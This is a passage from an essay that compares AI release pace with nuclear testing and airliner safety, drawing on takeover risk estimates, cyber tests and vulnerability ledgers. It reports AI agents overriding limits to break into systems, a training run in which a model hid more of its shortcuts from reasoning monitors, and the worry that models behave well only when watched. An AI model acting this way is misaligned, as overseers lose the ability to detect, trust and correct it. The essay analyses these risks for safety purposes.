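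These are personal judgments about different outcomes. People could lose control of the world to AI systems and still survive. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people would die because of one at 11%. He added that his numbers were imprecise and changed from day to day. There is no record of past takeovers to check such figures against.

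The agent incidents support part of Christiano's account. Bengio's explanation, that graders rewarded cheating they had failed to notice, describes the same fault in training. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real. But the Claude models in those incidents kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never hid their actions or coordinated with other agents. The incidents are evidence that models can override limits to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that they would try to take power.

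Sceptics object to describing AI's harm as sudden destruction. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* argues that AI is more like nuclear winter than nuclear war, because the damage spreads through connected systems in complex and uncertain ways. It cites harms already under way, including disinformation, polarisation and a weaker shared sense of reality. On this view, talk of extinction repeats the all-or-nothing thinking of the early Cold War and distracts from damage governments could reduce now.

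The sceptics have better evidence that their kind of harm exists, although how much AI has added to polarisation is disputed. Their analogy is less reassuring than it sounds, because famine after a nuclear war could kill far more people than the explosions. Governments would have more time to respond to slow damage, but they might not act unless a single event forced them to.

### What global reach changes

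Builders who share a danger have a reason to be careful, as did the physicists who calculated whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. But builders share the danger only in the worst case, and lesser harms can fall on other people. Nobody who planned the Trinity test lived in the Ratliffs' house, and nobody at OpenAI depended on the Medicare portal.

Even if a disaster would kill AI developers along with everyone else, that shared danger may not make them careful enough. Roughly one American logger in 1,000 dies at work each year, and people still take the job, though it doesn't expose their neighbours to the same risk. If AI developers accepted those odds for themselves while building something that could kill everyone, the expected toll on the rest of the world would be about eight million deaths a year. Developers' willingness to accept danger is therefore a poor guide to how much danger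 the public should bear.

Harm that spreads worldwide can also give rivals a common interest in limiting it. Soviet children drank contaminated milk too, which made the 1963 treaty easier to justify in both countries. AI developers and governments don't yet have a measurement like the tooth survey, which both sides could repeat and parents could understand.

Most people exposed to a worldwide hazard have no vote in the country that creates it and no contract with the company responsible. The history of fallout suggests that this lack of leverage matters a great deal. After Kodak threatened to sue in 1951, the Atomic Energy Commission agreed to warn film makers before tests so that they could protect their products, but it gave no such warning to families living downwind of the Nevada test site.

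Governments can complain on their citizens' behalf, with mixed results. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. The court told France to avoid tests that would drop fallout on the two countries' territory while the case was being considered, but France kept testing. In 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground, and the court then dismissed the case because there was nothing left to decide.

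Australia now faces a foreign company instead of a foreign state. Its government plans an AI safety regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or refusing independent checks of their models. Officials have also suggested a criminal offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, Albanese did not answer directly. The proposed penalties would give Australia some influence over companies that want to do business there, but executives in California would still decide which models to train and how quickly.

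## Repeated releases compared with one-shot tests

The scientists at Los Alamos had little chance to learn from small failures. They tested one plutonium bomb, at Trinity, before the United States dropped another on Nagasaki, and they never ran a full test of the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. AI companies can learn from every release, so one hasty decision may do less damage. Whether it does depends on a few conditions, most of which we can check against the records of 2026.

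### How airliners became safe

Airliners became safe largely through repeated cycles of use, failure and correction. In January 1954 a de Havilland Comet, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air near Elba. Engineers did not know why, so they made dozens of changes that might help, and Comets were carrying passengers again by late March. About two weeks later another broke up near Naples. The two crashes killed 56 people.

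The British government then withdrew the Comet's permission to fly. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and raised and lowered the pressure to imitate thousands of flights, until the cabin split at the corner of an opening. Repeated pressurisation had cracked the metal. Other manufacturers also used the finding, and the industry learned similar lessons from many later accidents. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

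Three conditions made this possible. People could see the failures and eventually trace the cause, though they had not yet found it when the Comets resumed flying in March. The failures were recoverable, because the government could ground every other Comet while investigators worked. Over the years, engineers also corrected faults faster than they introduced new ones.

The last condition depends on how often releases come out as well as on the engineers' skill. If engineers can fix 30 faults a month and each release adds 20, a backlog of 100 faults disappears in ten months with one release a month. With two releases a month, the backlog grows by 10 a month, even though the engineers work just as hard and no release is worse than before.

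### How fast the models change

The testing firm Artificial Analysis counted four new Google models in the seven weeks to 18 November 2026. Google's AI chief, Kavukcuoglu (2026), had announced the flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September in a post of the same name. Google usually released models more slowly. Its previous Pro model dated from February, and it had abandoned another, planned for June, because it missed internal targets, according to 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story.

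Pretraining loss is a better measure of how much changes between releases than the number of releases. It records how badly a newly pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. In November OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast.

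A forum user, gw (2026), offered a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line reflects a burst of catching up and may not last. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss had hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and that the sample of code was small.

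Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage of training where models practise tasks and receive rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Progress on two such indices has not sped up the way progress on loss has, and METR has offered only a tentative explanation (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google reported no significant overall acceleration of its AI research. METR's estimate is therefore good evidence that one ingredient of progress sped up at one company, but poor evidence that AI in general is improving seven times faster.

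OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants each company to set limits based on loss and other measures, and not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a milestone. This would tie the pace of change to the pace of learning, unlike a fixed wait such as Amodei's 60 to 90 days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. For example, companies could get around such a limit by doing more reinforcement learning.

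### Cheating that goes unmentioned

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch shortcuts, such as satisfying an automatic grader without doing the task. Google described a small training run, not part of any released model, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quoted the results. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the answers rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end.

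Cheating would have appeared to fall by more than half if judged only by mentions of shortcuts. If the signs in the answers track the true number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly level, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

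The finding is partly encouraging, because Google noticed the problem, published it and cites it as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning. But Google had to deliberately compare two runs to notice it. Developers who only watched the model and corrected what they saw would have made it look more honest while it cheated more.

Written reasoning may also become less informative. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra uses recurrent depth, a technique in which a model does some of its reasoning in repeated internal passes, without writing it down.

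Even failures that leave a trace can go unnoticed for weeks. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to record its agent's break-in at the Medicare portal, and Google released four models in less time than that.

### Finding flaws faster than people fix them

The best public count of flaws found and flaws fixed is for ordinary software. Anthropic has used its Claude models to search open-source programs for security flaws and keeps a public ledger of the results. The security firm VulnCheck has tracked the ledger in two reports, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported the second count.

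| Flaws | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the models | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reported to the programs' maintainers and still open | 2,096 | 4,866 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

In two months the models found almost 12,000 more possible flaws, and the ledger gained 15 fixes. Maintainers can only fix flaws they've been told about, so dividing fixes by findings overstates the problem. Of the flaws that maintainers had either fixed or still had open, the fixed share fell from about 9% to 4%.

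Human review is the bottleneck. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that staff had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates by hand. Maintainers then have to judge the reports, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) objects that part of VulnCheck's criticism misreads Anthropic's figures, and that the ledger omits whatever partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products.

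Most of these flaws existed before any model found them, so finding them is progress as long as defenders act before attackers do. Of the 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic was credited with finding, VulnCheck knew of only two that attackers had exploited. But the count is still a concern for the third condition, because better models speed up discovery much more than the human work that follows.

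In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested whether AI could also write the repairs. They asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious flaws under varying instructions. Few patches met their standard for success, which was to close every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause, much like the changes engineers made to the Comet before they understood the crashes. Newer models may do better, and the researchers thought AI could still help under close supervision by skilled engineers.

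### A test that lasted one attempt

A new airliner usually resembles the last one, so what engineers learned from the old one still applies. AI models change more abruptly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to break into a simulated small company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. AISI and outside experts then spent five months on a harder network, Zero Energy, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours*. Zero Energy had stronger security and no planted way in.

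OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed the Zero Energy cybersecurity test every time. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer".

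Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists good reasons not to read this result as proof that the public model could rob a real company. AISI had switched off the safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, OpenAI's models went from never succeeding on this test to always succeeding in one generation, and that jump is a problem for learning by iteration. A model that succeeded one time in ten would have given people a warning and some time to prepare.

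New releases don't always keep earlier improvements either. When Gemini 4 Argon could not answer a question correctly, it guessed 4% of the time instead of declining to answer, according to Artificial Analysis. Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google released to selected users four weeks later, guessed 11% of the time. Carbon still took first place in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking. *榜单第一，市值暴跌！Gemini 4 Carbon「速成」背后，谷歌一场豪赌*, a Chinese report from 雷峰网, asked why Google was in such a hurry.

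### Models that nobody can recall

Nobody can recall open weights once people have copied them, so Moonshot can use what it learns from misuse of Kimi K3.1 Pro to improve only the next model.

Companies also use new models internally before release. In principle this is a good way to learn, since there are fewer users and the staff know what to look for. But the agent that broke into the Medicare portal was internal, and withdrawing a flawed model may be too late if it has already helped train its successor.

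### The case for releasing often

Tests miss faults that millions of users find within days. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's own tests, although a few expert testers had felt that something was off. The company began withdrawing it three days after release, and later added tests for flattery to its pre-release checks. All three conditions held: people could see the fault in the text, OpenAI could undo the update, and it did so before releasing the next one.

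Safeguards against deliberate misuse have also improved over successive models. AISI reported in December 2025 that experts still got around a newer model's protections against biological misuse, but that doing so took about 40 times as much effort as for a model released six months earlier.

A company could release fewer models without slowing development. If it kept training new models but released one only every three years, the public would face a much larger change at once, and journalists, academics and competitors would have nothing new to test in the meantime. Los Alamos worked in roughly this way. Anthropic's two months of restricted access to Mythos Preview suggest that a company that releases often can still release a model in stages when it sees a particular danger.

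### A thousand nuclear tests

The United States carried out 1,054 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, so its weapons programme eventually had plenty of practice, some of which made testing safer. In December 1970, Baneberry, an underground test in Nevada, broke through the surface and released a radioactive cloud over workers at the site. The Atomic Energy Commission stopped testing for about six months, investigated, and tightened its review of the ground around each device. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported that the total radioactivity released by all tests since then was less than 1% of the amount released by Baneberry.

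Repeated testing also got people used to the danger. By February 1955, fallout from the Nevada tests had drifted over nearby towns several times. At a meeting that month, AEC commissioner Thomas Murray said, "We must not let anything interfere with this series of tests." His colleague Willard Libby thought people would have to learn to live with fallout. Earlier results could also mislead planners. The light fallout measured after the Mike test falsely reassured the planners of Castle Bravo.

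People who exceed a safety limit several times without harm come to treat exceeding it as normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger, called this the normalisation of deviance.

Frequent AI releases could have the same effect by making each one seem too small to need a full review. Fortune reported that in 2025 OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model", while promoting it as more capable than GPT-4o. The same article quoted an expert who found Google's safety document for Gemini 2.5 Pro meagre. Google's report on Argon is more than 90 pages long, so standards can also rise, though new laws may be part of the reason.

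The AEC could stop every American test after Baneberry because it ran them all. No AI company can stop its competitors' releases.

### When one failure ends the learning

The strongest objection to relying on iteration in AI is that a bad enough failure would leave nobody able to correct it. Airlines could learn from the Comet crashes because people outside the planes survived and could investigate.

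Suppose each new model carries a 1% chance of such a disaster. Over 20 releases, the chance of at least one is 18%. If people learn enough from each release to cut the next one's risk by a tenth, the total falls to 8%. If the danger grows faster than people learn, so that the risk rises by a tenth with each release, the total is 44%.

In all three invented cases, the most likely outcome is 20 releases without a disaster, with chances of 82%, 92% and 56%. Such a record would therefore be only weak evidence about whether the risk was falling or rising.

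Defenders of iteration can reply that small failures will come before large ones. In 2026, for example, agents broke into websites and did little damage, and OpenAI and Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access during tests. This reply is convincing for faults that appear while a model is still weak, but it fails for a model that behaves well whenever it might be caught. Google's accident suggests that ordinary training can unintentionally push a model some way toward that behavior. A longer gap between releases would help against such a model only if researchers used the time to look for faults that its behavior doesn't reveal.
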